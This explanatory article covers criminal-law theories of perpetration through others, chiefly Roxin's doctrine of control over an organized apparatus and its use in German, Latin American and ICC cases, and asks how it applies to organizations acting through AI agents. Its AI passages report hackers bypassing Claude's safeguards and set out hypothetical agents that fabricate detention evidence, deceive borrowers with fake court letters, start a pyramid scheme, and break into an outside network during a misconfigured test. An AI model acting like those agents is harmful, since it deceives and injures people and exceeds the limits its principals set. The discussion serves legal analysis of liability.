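# Criminal responsibility when organizations act through AI agents

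## How criminal law treats people who act through others

Criminal law has rules for deciding who answers for a crime when one person wants it and someone or something else carries it out. Judges and scholars developed these rules in cases about poisoners who used unwitting messengers, and later about heads of state who ordered crimes. Governments and companies now hand work to AI agents, and lawyers disagree about who is criminally responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human employee did it. One theory in that dispute comes from the German scholar Claus Roxin, who built on older, simpler rules to argue that a leader can commit crimes through an organization whose members are themselves fully guilty.

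### Conduct and mental element

A crime normally has two parts. Conduct (*actus reus*) is what the person does, or fails to do despite a legal duty to act. The mental element (*mens rea*) is what the person meant, knew or foresaw at the time. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, notes that wanting a harmful result is not enough without conduct that caused it.

Criminal law distinguishes degrees of mental fault. A driver who kills a pedestrian on purpose commits murder, while one who does so while reading a text message is negligent and commits a much lesser crime. Recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, lies between the two. Many crimes cannot be committed through negligence. German law punishes only intentional conduct unless a provision expressly covers negligence, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal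 Court, requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise for a particular crime.

### Perpetrators and accessories

A man robs a petrol station with a gun that a friend lent him for the purpose. The robber is the perpetrator, the person the law treats as having committed the crime. The friend is an accessory, a person who orders, instigates or assists a crime that someone else commits.

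Germany and the International Criminal Court separate these roles sharply. The German Criminal Code has one section for whoever commits an offence "himself or through another" and further sections for those who induce or assist. Article 25 of the Rome Statute likewise lists committing a crime separately from ordering it and from aiding it. The University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility* presents the article alongside the German provisions. To distinguish the roles, German scholars and the Court's judges ask who controlled the crime, meaning who decided whether and how it would happen. The robber had that control because he could have turned round at the door of the petrol station, whereas his friend was at home by then and could not have stopped him.

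Whether someone is convicted as a perpetrator, an instigator or an aider can affect the sentence. German law prescribes life imprisonment for murder, but a court that convicts someone of aiding a murder must lower the sentencing range, which reduces the minimum to three years. Instigators face the same penalty as perpetrators, so for a leader who gives orders, the difference between those two labels is mostly one of stigma. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco 2026) describes perpetration as the conduct of the person most responsible for the offence. Calling a minister who ordered a massacre an instigator therefore treats the guard who fired as more responsible than the minister.

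Whether someone counts as a perpetrator or an aider has sometimes decided whether they could be tried. In German law, *murder* can depend on personal characteristics of the killer, such as a base motive. A 1968 law required courts to reduce the penalty for accessories who lacked the relevant characteristic. The lower penalty carried a limitation period of only fifteen years, which the Federal Court of Justice counted from May 8, 1945. As *300000 counts of aiding and abetting murder* recounts, it became impossible to prosecute anyone for aiding a Nazi murder unless proceedings had begun before May 8, 1960. In this "cold amnesty", as Germans call it, desk officials whom the courts classed as aiders went free, while perpetrators of the same murders could still be prosecuted.

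Accessory liability also requires a crime committed by someone else. The German provision on instigation applies to a person who induces another person to commit an unlawful act intentionally. Coco concludes that if a fully autonomous system carries out the whole act, and the law does not attribute a mental element to it, nobody has committed a crime that a human could have aided. A prosecutor who wants to convict the human behind such a system therefore has to look first to the rules on perpetrators.

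Other countries give the distinction much less weight. In England, under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, prosecutors can charge an accessory as a principal, the English term for a perpetrator. The accessory must still have intended to assist or encourage the crime, though the help can be slight. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites a 1997 English Court of Appeal ruling that a husband gives enough encouragement if he answers "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to kill the husband's wife. In the United States, federal law punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes another person to do an act that would be a federal offence.

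A few systems went further and adopted a unitary theory, under which anyone who contributes to a crime with the required mental element has committed it. The judge considers the size of each person's part only at sentencing. Stewart (2016), in *The Strangely Familiar History of the Unitary Theory of Perpetration*, traces the idea to the German professor Christoph Karl Stübel, who wrote in 1828 under the influence of a new account of causation. On that account a cause is any condition without which the result would not have occurred, so the person who supplies the weapon and the person who fires it both cause the death. An international congress of criminal lawyers endorsed the theory at St Petersburg in 1902, and Norway, Denmark, Italy, Brazil and Austria each adopted it in place of the sharp division between perpetrators and accomplices. Norwegian scholars thought the old categories intellectually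 unsound, the Danes were tired of the practical trouble they caused, and Austria wanted to avoid having to relabel a defendant whose role turned out to be different from the one in the charge.

Stewart wants international courts to follow the five countries with unitary systems, so his history is also an argument for that approach. He admits that he relies mainly on secondary sources and that enthusiasm for the approach has probably disappeared in at least one of the five. Still, these systems show that the label "perpetrator" has limited importance. Where the unitary theory applies, it makes little practical difference whether a leader committed a crime or merely instigated it, but what the leader knew and wanted matters just as much as it does in Germany.

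### Committing a crime oneself or through someone else

Direct perpetration means committing a crime oneself, with or without a tool. A man who smashes his neighbour's window with a stone commits the crime himself, and so does a man who sets his dog on the neighbour. German lawyers do not say that the dog's owner acted "through another", because they read "another" in the criminal code as a human being. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this reading excludes both animals and companies.

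Indirect perpetration means committing a crime by using another person as the means. The simplest form uses an innocent agent, someone who performs the act but is not responsible for it. For example, a thief at an airport falsely claims a stranger's suitcase and has a porter carry it to his taxi. The thief has committed theft, but the porter, who believed him, has done nothing wrong. Krook retells the old English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had not given the child the apple himself. His wife, who did not know about the poison, was innocent.

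A person can be an innocent agent without being deceived. The agent may be a child, such as one whom an adult tells to pour a drug into someone's glass, or a person too mentally ill to understand the act. In all these cases, German doctrine requires the person behind to control what the person in front does, through superior knowledge or a stronger will, and to exploit the defect that makes the other blameless, so giving orders is not enough by itself.

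Someone also does not become an indirect perpetrator merely because the person they act through escapes punishment. Kızılırmak borrows an example from the Turkish scholar Önok, in which someone urges a member of parliament to use abusive language in a speech. Immunity protects the member from prosecution, but the member understood the words and chose to say them, so the person who urged it is only an instigator.

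That example reflects the responsibility principle, under which a person who acts freely and culpably normally cannot be another person's instrument. A restaurant owner who pays an acquaintance to burn down a rival's premises is an instigator of arson, however much he wanted the fire, because the acquaintance knew what he was doing and could have refused. The principle respects each adult's free decision, but it also tends to exclude people at the top of a hierarchy from being classed as perpetrators. Roxin's theory is an exception to it. The Rome Statute also leaves room for exceptions, since it covers crimes committed through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

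### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means, with little human input along the way. In Krook's example, an ordinary chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, whereas an agent buys the ticket. Most agents in late 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots, with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The model receives a goal, works out a first step, carries it out with one of the tools, reads the result and decides what to do next. It repeats this process until it judges the task finished or reaches a limit.

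More than one party shapes what the agent does. The developer trains the model and builds in restrictions, including standing instructions that the user may never see. The organization that deploys the agent decides which accounts and records it can access. The user supplies the goal, often in a sentence or two.

An organization with a large task can run many agents at once under a coordinating agent. The coordinating agent takes the goal from a human manager, divides it into smaller jobs and starts other agents, each with written instructions. It collects their results and, if an agent fails, can give its job to another. The agents may all be copies of one model, or the organization may use different models for research, writing and payments. A manager can start all this with one instruction and never read the thousands that the coordinating agent then writes.

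Such a chain can also end with people. Krook describes online platforms where AI agents hire people for errands, and imagines an agent splitting an attack into harmless-looking purchases, with one person buying fertilizer and another a backpack. Because neither knows of the plan, both are innocent agents in law, although their instructions came from software.

### Crimes with AI and harms that nobody intended

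Coco distinguishes violations committed *with* AI from violations committed *by* AI. In a crime with AI, a human wants the harm and uses the system to cause it. Krook cites a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers bypassed the safeguards of its Claude model and used it to attack about thirty organizations, a few of them successfully. Claude carried out most of the operation, but the hackers intended the break-ins, so no new theory is needed to treat them as criminals.

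The other kind of harm has no such person behind it. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and finds some weeks later that it has founded a pyramid scheme with staff and weekly meetings. The user never intended a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person. *AI Crime*, a researcher's project page at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, reserves the term "AI crime" for cases close to this one. The agent must have pursued its goal strategically, in a way that conflicts with what its developers or users intended or with ethical norms. Its behaviour must also be something a human would be guilty of if they did it with the required mental element. The definition excludes a factory robot that injures a worker because a sensor has failed.

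A responsibility gap arises when no human meets the conditions of liability for harm caused through an AI agent. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) calls this a *liability gap* and links it to the growing autonomy of agents, because the more an agent decides for itself, the harder it is to trace the act back to a user, owner or programmer. Prosecutors may also charge whoever was closest to the harm. After a self-driving test car that belonged to Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, they found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the safety driver. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the case as a sign that blame can settle on the closest human, however much or little control that person had. The example is weaker than it looks, because the driver was there to watch the road and take over, and the car had not chosen an unlawful means to an end.

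### Three invented cases

Leaders who want a result and leave the method to their agents fall between the hackers and the astonished owner of a pyramid scheme. Three hypothetical cases cover the range.

In Case A, a country's security minister heads a department in which a coordinating agent directs several thousand AI agents. The minister orders the agents to prepare detention files against members of an ethnic minority and to make up evidence where none exists. They write false witness statements and travel records, attach them to the names of real people and enter the files in the state's detention system. No official checks a file before it takes effect, and thousands of people are detained.

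In Case B, the director of a licensed consumer lender gives the company's AI agents a collection target for the quarter and tells them to meet it by whatever means work. The agents find that frightened borrowers pay sooner. They send letters that imitate court orders and charge fees that are not in any contract, and borrowers pay money they do not owe. The director has never mentioned deception, and sees the collection figures every week without asking how the agents achieve them.

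In Case C, a software company tests how well its AI agent can find weaknesses in a computer network. The engineers believe the agent is working inside a closed simulation, and tell it so. But a mistake in the set-up has left the test connected to the internet. The agent breaks into the systems of an outside firm and copies its customer records. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the engineers learn of it only when the firm complains.

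## The theory of control over an organization and the courts that adopted it

Adolf Eichmann ran the office in Berlin that organized the deportation of Europe's Jews to the Nazi death camps. A court in Jerusalem sentenced him to death in December 1961, and Israel hanged him the following year. The judges did not find that he had killed anyone with his own hands. The men who did the killing knew what they were doing, and a court could convict them of murder. This created a difficulty for German criminal lawyers, because under the responsibility principle Eichmann had not committed the murders through these men, and the ordinary rules made him their accessory.

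In a letter asking for clemency, Eichmann set himself apart from the responsible leaders who, he wrote, had used people like him as instruments. Opinio Juris' *Eichmann Called Himself an Instrument* (2016) contrasts the letter with the view of Claus Roxin, who thought that Eichmann had used others as his instruments and built a theory of perpetration to explain how.

West German courts at the time distinguished perpetrators from accessories by asking whether the defendant had wanted the crime as his own or had only wanted to support someone else's. In 1962 the Federal Court of Justice applied this test to Bohdan Stashynsky, a KGB agent who had killed two Ukrainian exiles in Munich with a poison spray. He had acted alone, but the court convicted him only of aiding murder because it regarded the crimes as those of the officials in Moscow who had ordered them. By the same reasoning, an official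 who had sent victims to their deaths could be treated as an accessory if he said that he had only done his duty.

Other lawyers had come close to an answer before Roxin. Czisnik (2021), in *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963*, finds part of it in a 1946 essay by Gustav Radbruch, a law professor and former justice minister. Radbruch argued that an informer who denounced a neighbour, expecting a Nazi court to pass a death sentence, had committed murder through the judges. He added that anyone who misuses a right of command over people who owe him obedience is also an indirect perpetrator, but he did not develop the idea.

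At Nuremberg the American prosecutor Robert Jackson described the Nazi state as a pyramid of power that stood outside the law under a single command. He relied on the Anglo-American idea of conspiracy and wanted the tribunal to declare whole organizations criminal, so that later courts could convict their members. This approach failed against the Reich cabinet, which the judges refused to treat as a criminal organization, partly because it had not really acted as a group after 1937. Czisnik objects that the lack of cabinet meetings reflected how the regime worked, since ministers who blindly obeyed a remote leader had no need to confer.

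The theory in Roxin's 1963 article did not require the officials to have planned anything together. The *Juristenzeitung*, a leading law journal, rejected the article. Roxin later said this was the only such rejection of his career and saw it as evidence that the subject was still politically sensitive. Another journal published the article the same year.

### The organization as the instrument

In *El dominio de organización como forma independiente de autoría mediata*, a 2006 lecture in Seville, Roxin begins by rejecting the two other labels that critics have proposed for such a leader. One is co-perpetration, in which people decide on a crime together and share the work. A desk official who orders a killing does not decide on it jointly with the man who receives the order, takes no part in the killing, and usually does not know who will do it.

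The other label is instigation. An instigator leaves it to someone else to decide whether and how to commit the crime, as the restaurant owner did with his arsonist. In a criminal organization, the people at the top decide. The man at the bottom has often come to the scene by chance and can change little there, and his refusal will normally not save the victim.

The remaining option is indirect perpetration, which critics oppose by invoking the responsibility principle. Roxin thinks the leader's instrument is the apparatus, and that these critics wrongly take it to be the individual killer. He accepts that a leader cannot control a killer's free decision. In his view, the leader controls the apparatus, which consists of many people in fixed positions who perform different tasks and whose combined work secures the result. No single member has a decisive role, because the apparatus can draw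 on others who are willing to do the same thing.

Two people can therefore control the same killing in different ways. The guard who fires has control because he performs the act. The leader has control because he can bring about the death through the organization without performing any part of the act himself. The guard's guilt is thus no reason to doubt the leader's. Lawyers call the leader a "perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

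In the older cases, lawyers looked for something wrong with the person who carried out the act, such as ignorance, fear or immaturity. Roxin instead asks how surely the leader, given his own position in the events, could produce the result. The suitcase thief at the airport depends on one porter, who may notice the name on the luggage tag. The commandant of a death camp does not depend on any one person in this way. Roxin argues that since almost everyone accepts that the thief is a perpetrator, it would be strange to deny that the commandant is one, because he has firmer control over the outcome.

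Under Roxin's theory, a leader need not know how his subordinates will carry out an order. Ambos, in *Command responsibility and Organisationsherrschaft*, illustrates this with a 1999 interview in which Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, said that the head of the army asks what his secret police chief is going to do, but that how to do it is up to the police chief. Ambos comments that what matters under the theory is the leader's certainty that someone will execute the order somehow.

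### The four conditions

Roxin had required command, replaceability and detachment from the law from the start. By 2006 he had added the subordinates' heightened readiness to act.

*Command* means that the person has authority to give orders within a tightly run organization and uses it to bring about crimes. This condition determines who in a large apparatus counts as a perpetrator, and people below the top can meet it. Roxin includes a concentration camp commandant who ordered murders on instructions from his own superiors. A hierarchy can therefore contain indirect perpetrators at several levels. A member of the camp's service staff who neither ordered a killing nor helped to carry one out can be an aider at most, and only if he knowingly furthered the crimes.

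*Replaceability* means that if one subordinate refuses, another will carry out the order, so the leader can be certain that it will be done. Critics have attacked this condition more than any other. Some point to the Berlin Wall, where a border guard could have missed on purpose and let a refugee escape. Roxin replies that East Germany made its guard posts watch one another, so such an escape was a breakdown of the system. He adds that breakdowns are more common when a criminal relies on someone he has deceived, and nobody doubts that the deceiver is an indirect perpetrator.

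He accepts a limit to the theory. If a secret service recruits the only specialist able to commit a particular crime, without seriously coercing him, it has only instigated the crime. The same goes for a criminal organization that orders forged passports from an independent workshop. A private individual could also have hired the specialist or the workshop, so the organization's machinery contributed nothing.

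*Detachment from the law* means that the organization operates outside the legal order, but only in the field of its crimes. East Germany and even the Nazi state applied valid law in many other areas. Today's courts decide whether the East German shootings or the Nazi extermination lay outside the law, so a regime cannot make its murders lawful by passing a statute that permits them.

Roxin's reason for the condition is practical. If East German law had forbidden guards to shoot at refugees and a few officials had ordered it without authority, any guard could have refused by appealing to the law, so those officials could not have counted on being obeyed. A subordinate can no longer refuse in this way only when the relevant part of the state works criminally as a whole. Some supporters of the theory, including Ambos, dispute the condition.

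*Readiness to act* covers the pressures that make a member of such an organization more likely to commit the crime than a person acting alone. Newcomers want to fit in. Some members are ambitious, some believe in the cause, and others enjoy cruelty and expect to get away with it. Reluctant members fear losing their post or tell themselves that someone else will commit the crime if they do not. Roxin counts these pressures because together they raise the chance that an order succeeds, but he does not claim that they excuse anyone. Readiness makes refusals rare, and replaceability matters once a subordinate has refused.

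### Argentina, Germany and Peru

Ambos lists the Jerusalem judgment against Eichmann among the cases that applied the theory, but the judges ruled two years before Roxin published it. They did reach a similar view, holding that in crimes on this scale responsibility generally increases with distance from the man who uses the weapon.

The first major judgment to adopt Roxin's reasoning came from Argentina, where the armed forces had seized power in 1976 and made thousands of people disappear. After the return to democracy, a federal appeals court in Buenos Aires tried nine former junta members. In December 1985 it convicted five and acquitted four. General Jorge Videla and Admiral Emilio Massera received life sentences.

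The court found that the commanders had secretly established a criminal method of fighting subversion, in which units abducted suspects, took them to clandestine detention sites and tortured them for information. The commanders left lower-ranking officers wide freedom to decide whether a prisoner went free, faced trial or died, but in the court's view they still controlled the system, which they had set up and kept running. The judges held that this control made the commanders indirect perpetrators, and that the individual kidnapper or torturer mattered little because someone else would have taken his place. They thus relied on command and replaceability. They also found that the secret orders ran alongside the written rules that formally governed the military, which comes close to Roxin's idea of detachment.

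In December 1986, about a year after the theory's first success in a high-profile trial, Argentina's Supreme Court rejected it but upheld the convictions. By three votes to two, the judges declined to treat commanders as perpetrators of crimes carried out by fully responsible subordinates. They reclassified the commanders as "necessary participants", people whose help was indispensable to a crime that others committed. Argentine law gives necessary participants the same penalty as perpetrators, and the life sentences stood.

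In July 1994 the German Federal Court of Justice adopted the theory, this time with lasting effect, in the case of three members of East Germany's National Defence Council, which set border policy: Heinz Keßler, a former defence minister; Fritz Streletz, his chief of staff; and Hans Albrecht, a regional party leader. Gunfire and mines along the border had killed people trying to flee to the West. A Berlin court had convicted Keßler and Streletz of instigating manslaughter and Albrecht of aiding it. The Federal Court of Justice held all three to be indirect perpetrators, although courts had also convicted the soldiers who fired.

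The judges adapted Roxin's list. They held that a leader can be a perpetrator behind a fully responsible subordinate when he exploits an organization in which his contribution sets off regular procedures and leads almost automatically to the crime. He must know this, exploit the subordinate's unconditional readiness to act, and want the result as the product of his own conduct. The formula does not separately require that subordinates be replaceable or that the organization be detached from the law. Leaving out detachment allowed the court to remark that the same approach could solve the problem of responsibility in business enterprises, though Roxin denies that it can.

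Reclassifying Keßler and Streletz as perpetrators did not change their sentences, because German law punishes instigators as severely as perpetrators. Albrecht's sentence rose from four and a half years to five years and one month. The court later applied the same reasoning to Egon Krenz, East Germany's last communist leader.

In April 2009 a chamber of Peru's Supreme Court examined each of Roxin's conditions and sentenced former president Alberto Fujimori to 25 years in prison. The Colina group, a secret detachment of army intelligence, had shot fifteen people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima in 1991, and in 1992 had abducted and killed nine students and a professor from La Cantuta university. The case also covered the kidnapping of a journalist and a businessman. The judges had no written order from Fujimori to kill anyone and inferred his role from circumstantial evidence,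 including his control over the intelligence services and the protection the killers received afterwards.

The chamber convicted Fujimori as an indirect perpetrator through an organized apparatus of power. It required an existing hierarchical organization that was detached from the law, a leader with command over it, and subordinates who were replaceable and especially ready to carry out the crimes. Peru still had courts and statutes in the early 1990s, so detachment could only mean that part of the state acted outside the law in the area of its crimes.

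The judges went further than Roxin on replaceability. The Colina group was small and its members had special training, so one could doubt whether the army had identical substitutes. The judges distinguished negative replaceability, where someone else steps in when a subordinate refuses, from positive replaceability, where the leader can choose the people best suited to the job from a pool of candidates. Positive replaceability makes it easier to convict the leader of a specialized unit, but it also weakens the original argument, because having good candidates to choose from beforehand does not guarantee the result if the chosen one refuses at the scene. A second chamber of the Supreme Court upheld the conviction later that year.

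### The Rome Statute and the Katanga decision

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) gave the theory a textual basis. Under Article 25(3)(a), a person is responsible for committing a crime "as an individual, jointly with another or through another person". Since the article applies even if that other person is criminally responsible, the responsibility principle does not prevent the conviction of a leader who acts through guilty subordinates. The judges have read control, organizations and replaceability into the article, which mentions none of them. Lawyers now dispute whether "another person" could include an AI agent.

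The judges first adopted the idea of control over the crime in 2007, in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. They extended it to control over an organization in September 2008, when a pre-trial chamber confirmed charges against two other Congolese commanders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui. A pre-trial chamber decides whether there are "substantial grounds to believe" that the suspect committed the crimes, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for conviction.

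The case concerned an attack on the village of Bogoro in February 2003, in which fighters killed about two hundred people. According to the prosecution, Katanga commanded Ngiti fighters and Ngudjolo commanded Lendu fighters. Each militia obeyed only its own leaders, so neither man controlled all the attackers. The judges therefore combined two parts of Article 25(3)(a). They reasoned that the commanders had acted jointly, because they shared a plan and each made an essential contribution to it, and that each had also acted through other people, because he controlled his militia. On this reasoning, Katanga was responsible for killings by the Lendu fighters as well as those by his own men. Lawyers call this combination indirect co-perpetration. Later chambers have also used it where several leaders together control a single organization.

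For control over an organization, the pre-trial judges required a hierarchy, a leader with authority over it, and subordinates who complied with orders almost automatically. They did not require the organization to be detached from the law. Automatic compliance could be shown by proving that subordinates were replaceable or that they had undergone strict and violent training, such as when a militia abducts children and accustoms them to shooting and killing.

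Neither man was convicted under the theory at trial. The judges acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012 for lack of proof that he had led the Lendu fighters. In 2014 they convicted Katanga, but only as an accessory who had contributed to a crime by a group. They found too little evidence that the Ngiti militia was organized tightly enough, or that Katanga had enough power over it, for him to have controlled the crimes.

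Outside the Rome Statute, the theory has little support in international law. In 2003 trial judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb politician Milomir Stakić on a similar basis. In 2006 the appeals judges replaced that basis with joint criminal enterprise, which makes members of a common criminal plan responsible for one another's crimes. *Indirect Co-Perpetration*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, surveys international instruments, national cases and legislation and finds little evidence that anyone else accepts the combined form. The ICC judges can therefore rely on the treaty, but they can hardly claim that the theory binds all states.

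### From states to armed groups

Roxin developed his theory with states in mind, but he has said that it can also cover terrorist groups and some forms of organized crime if they meet the conditions. Peruvian judges applied it to a non-state group before the Fujimori case. Ambos lists an October 2006 judgment against Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist guerrilla movement Shining Path. Its fighters had murdered 69 villagers around Lucanamarca in 1983, and the judges held that Guzmán had committed the murders through the organization.

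Detachment from the law is easy to show for a guerrilla movement because the movement itself is illegal. Replaceability is harder to show because a rebel group may have only a few hundred fighters, far fewer than a state's army. Rebel groups also lack a state's established offices and procedures. Judges who apply the theory to them have therefore looked mainly at how leaders enforce obedience.

In July 2019 an ICC trial chamber convicted Bosco Ntaganda, a senior commander in Lubanga's militia, and later sentenced him to thirty years. He had committed some of the crimes himself, including the murder of a priest. The chamber convicted him of most of the others as an indirect co-perpetrator. It found that he and the other leaders had planned to drive the Lendu out of parts of the Ituri region, and that the leaders controlled the troops through a military hierarchy, training and harsh punishment.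 The Appeals Chamber upheld the judgment in 2021, though the Court's judges disagreed about the theory.

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) fought the Ugandan government from the late 1980s and filled its ranks with abducted children. It took Dominic Ongwen when he was about nine, and he rose to command a brigade. The ICC convicted him of 61 crimes in February 2021 and later sentenced him to 25 years. The judges held that he had committed some through the soldiers of his brigade, some jointly with other LRA leaders through their soldiers, and some personally. The Appeals Chamber confirmed the conviction in December 2022.

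The evidence against Joseph Kony, the LRA's founder, shows most clearly how the group enforced obedience. In November 2025, the ICC (2025) confirmed the charges against him in his absence. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts 39 charges, 29 of which treat him as an indirect co-perpetrator or, alternatively, as someone who ordered or induced the crimes. Ugandan security services intercepted the LRA's radio traffic for years, and their logbooks show Kony appointing commanders, receiving reports, and threatening or ordering the death of members who disobeyed. Former fighters described beatings, threats against their families, and new captives being forced to kill those who had tried to escape.

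Kony often gave standing orders to attack civilians and left the choice of target to his commanders. The ICC judges accepted this and held that attacks he had not specifically ordered could still follow from his general directives. They had strong evidence of his authority in radio logs that three separate Ugandan services kept at the time. The charges remain untested at trial because Kony is still at large and the Court cannot try him in his absence.

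Terror on this scale weakens the case for using Roxin's theory, which he devised for subordinates who could have refused. A boy who was abducted by a militia and will be killed if he disobeys may not be responsible at all, in which case his commander is an indirect perpetrator under the older rules on coercion and children. The theory is needed for the adult volunteers in the same group. ICC judges rarely separate the two kinds of fighter when they decide whether a leader had control, because they can convict the leader under the Statute in either case.

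Prosecutors have had more trouble with looser groups. In July 2025 the Court convicted two leaders of the Anti-Balaka, a group of mainly Christian militias in the Central African Republic. Alfred Yekatom commanded fighters and took part in operations himself, and Opinio Juris' *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (2025) describes how the judges combined direct and indirect perpetration to cover both roles. The judges rejected the prosecution's main theory against Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, the movement's national coordinator, and convicted him of aiding the crimes.

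A few months later the Court convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militias in Sudan's Darfur region. ASIL reported in December 2025 that he was found guilty on 27 counts and sentenced to twenty years. An appeal against the conviction was pending at that time, according to the ICC. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* notes that the judges relied on co-perpetration, ordering and inducing, and did not adopt the broader reading of control from the Lubanga and Katanga cases. They saw the Janjaweed's command structure as fluid and overlapping, so Abd-Al-Rahman's authority was real but not absolute.

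Ngiti fighters, the Anti-Balaka and the Janjaweed all committed mass crimes under identifiable leaders, but influence over armed followers was not enough to make those leaders perpetrators through an organization. Prosecutors have done best where they could show ranks, working communications and punishment for disobedience, as they did for the Lord's Resistance Army.

### The Duterte case

Prosecutors again applied the theory to a state in the case of Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022. He faces three counts of murder and attempted murder as crimes against humanity, for killings in his "war on drugs" and in the years before it, when he was mayor and vice mayor of Davao City. The charges cover 78 named victims, two of whom survived, as examples of a larger number. Pre-trial judges confirmed all three counts in April 2026.

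The ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) contains the Court's current test for indirect co-perpetration. The suspect and others must share a plan that involves crimes or makes them virtually certain. They must control the people who carry out the crimes by "subjugating the will of the direct perpetrators". The suspect's contribution must be essential, meaning that without it the crimes would not have happened or would have happened in a significantly different way. The confirmed charges use Roxin's vocabulary, describing the killers as "fungible within the apparatus" and referring to their "automatic compliance" with orders.

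The judges described two organizations. The first was a death squad in Davao, made up of police officers and hired gunmen who took orders through police "handlers". Witnesses said nobody could be killed without Duterte's clearance. According to the charges, after he became president he put trusted men from Davao in charge of national agencies and repeated the model across the country. Insiders testified that members who disobeyed, knew too much or tried to leave were tortured or killed, while others were paid for each killing.

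These kinds of evidence do not prove control equally well. Offering money, as the restaurant owner does to his arsonist, does not by itself turn an instigator into a perpetrator. Violence against those who refuse is much closer to what the theory requires, but much of the testimony about it comes from insiders, who have a motive to blame their superiors. Data on the killings provide evidence that does not depend on insiders. When Duterte temporarily took the national police off the anti-drugs campaign in January 2017, the data showed the "first sustained drop in rate of killings per night" of his presidency. The ICC judges treated this as a sign that he controlled how the policy was carried out.

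The judges did not ask whether the Philippine police had detached itself from the law. The defence cited speeches and official documents that told officers to respect human rights and to shoot only in self-defence. The judges answered that some of these also contained explicit instructions to kill unlawfully, and that officers planted guns and drugs on the dead. The national police also did ordinary police work throughout, so the case fits Roxin's view that an organization need only be detached from the law in the area of its crimes. The defence also argued that the killings continued after Duterte left office. The judges found this irrelevant to whether his contribution was essential while he was in power.

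After the charges against Duterte were confirmed, the defence asked for the prosecution to refile them. The trial chamber refused (Tordesillas, *Original charges against Duterte stay; ICC rejects defense's motion to refile charges*, October 2026). On the advice of a panel of experts, the judges had also found Duterte, who is 81, fit to stand trial (ICC, *Situation in the Philippines*, 2026). The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty (AFP, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026).

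The Court has tried a former president on this theory once before. Laurent Gbagbo of Ivory Coast was accused of committing crimes through forces loyal to him. In 2019, after the prosecution had presented its evidence, the judges found it too weak and acquitted him. The confirmed charges against Duterte also include ordering, inducing and aiding the murders, so the trial judges could convict him as an accessory even if prosecutors cannot prove control.

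## The case against the theory even for human organizations

Many criminal lawyers think Roxin's theory fails even for the human organizations he had in mind. If a general does not commit murder through the soldiers who obey him, it is hard to see why a minister would commit a crime through AI agents. The critics include German professors, who argued with Roxin for decades, and several judges of the International Criminal Court. Some of their objections assume that the subordinate is a free person who could have refused, and these may not apply to AI agents. Their objections about vague terms and weak proof apply whether people or AI agents carry out the orders.

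### Controlling a free person

Roxin holds that the guard who fires acts freely and that the leader nevertheless controls the killing. The German professor Harro Otto thinks this is a contradiction. His essay appears in *Aparatos organizados de poder* (Otto, Ambos and colleagues, 2020), a Colombian collection of German writing on the theory. Otto objects that Roxin derives the leader's control from the increased probability that the crime will happen. If the leader can count on obedience to that extent, the people who obey cannot be as free as their criminal convictions imply.

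Roxin answers that the regular working of such an apparatus is a fact, not a hypothesis. Hernán Darío Orozco López, who wrote the introduction to the collection, does not think this meets the objection. He points out that Roxin's claim that one refusal will not save the victim assumes that at least one other subordinate will obey, although each could refuse.

That assumption is less damaging than Orozco López suggests. A police chief can predict roughly how many burglaries a city will see next year, even though every burglar acts freely and is guilty. But the police chief does not control the burglaries. A leader, unlike the police chief, has given an order, but so has a restaurant owner who pays for an arson, and the law treats the owner as an instigator. The dispute therefore depends on what control means. Roxin's leader has control if it means near-certainty about the result, but not if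 it means power over another person's choice.

Iván Meini, a Peruvian professor who defends a modified version of the theory, accepts that the leader has no power over the gunman's choice. In *Problemas de autoría y participación en la criminalidad estatal organizada* (Meini, 2005), he argues that the responsibility principle suits crimes between individuals, whereas an organization commits a collective wrong. In his view, the gunman is an instrument only from the leader's point of view, much like the organization's money or vehicles, and is still a perpetrator when his own guilt is judged.

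Meini adds that German lawyers already recognize that a person used as an instrument for a crime can sometimes be guilty too. In a 1988 case, two people persuaded a gullible policeman that a demon called the Cat King would kill millions unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, but she survived. The Federal Court of Justice held him guilty because he could have realized that the act was unlawful. It also held that the two people had attempted the murder through him. The comparison gives Roxin only limited support, because the policeman was badly mistaken, while Roxin's guards know what they are doing.

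Rolf Herzberg and Thomas Rotsch, two other German critics, would convict the leader of instigation. They argue that ordering a crime is a textbook way of instigating it, and see no reason to call it anything more if the recipient can freely refuse. Roxin replies that an instigator must find someone, win him over and overcome his resistance, while a leader need only give the order. Meini thinks this goes too far, because replaceability matters only if some subordinates may refuse. He argues instead from the case where one soldier refuses and another kills. If the leader is treated as an instigator, he has only tried to instigate the first soldier, although his order was always going to reach someone who would carry it out. This describes organizations well, but the leader also instigated the soldier who killed, so the example does not show that convicting him of instigation would leave the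 death unpunished.

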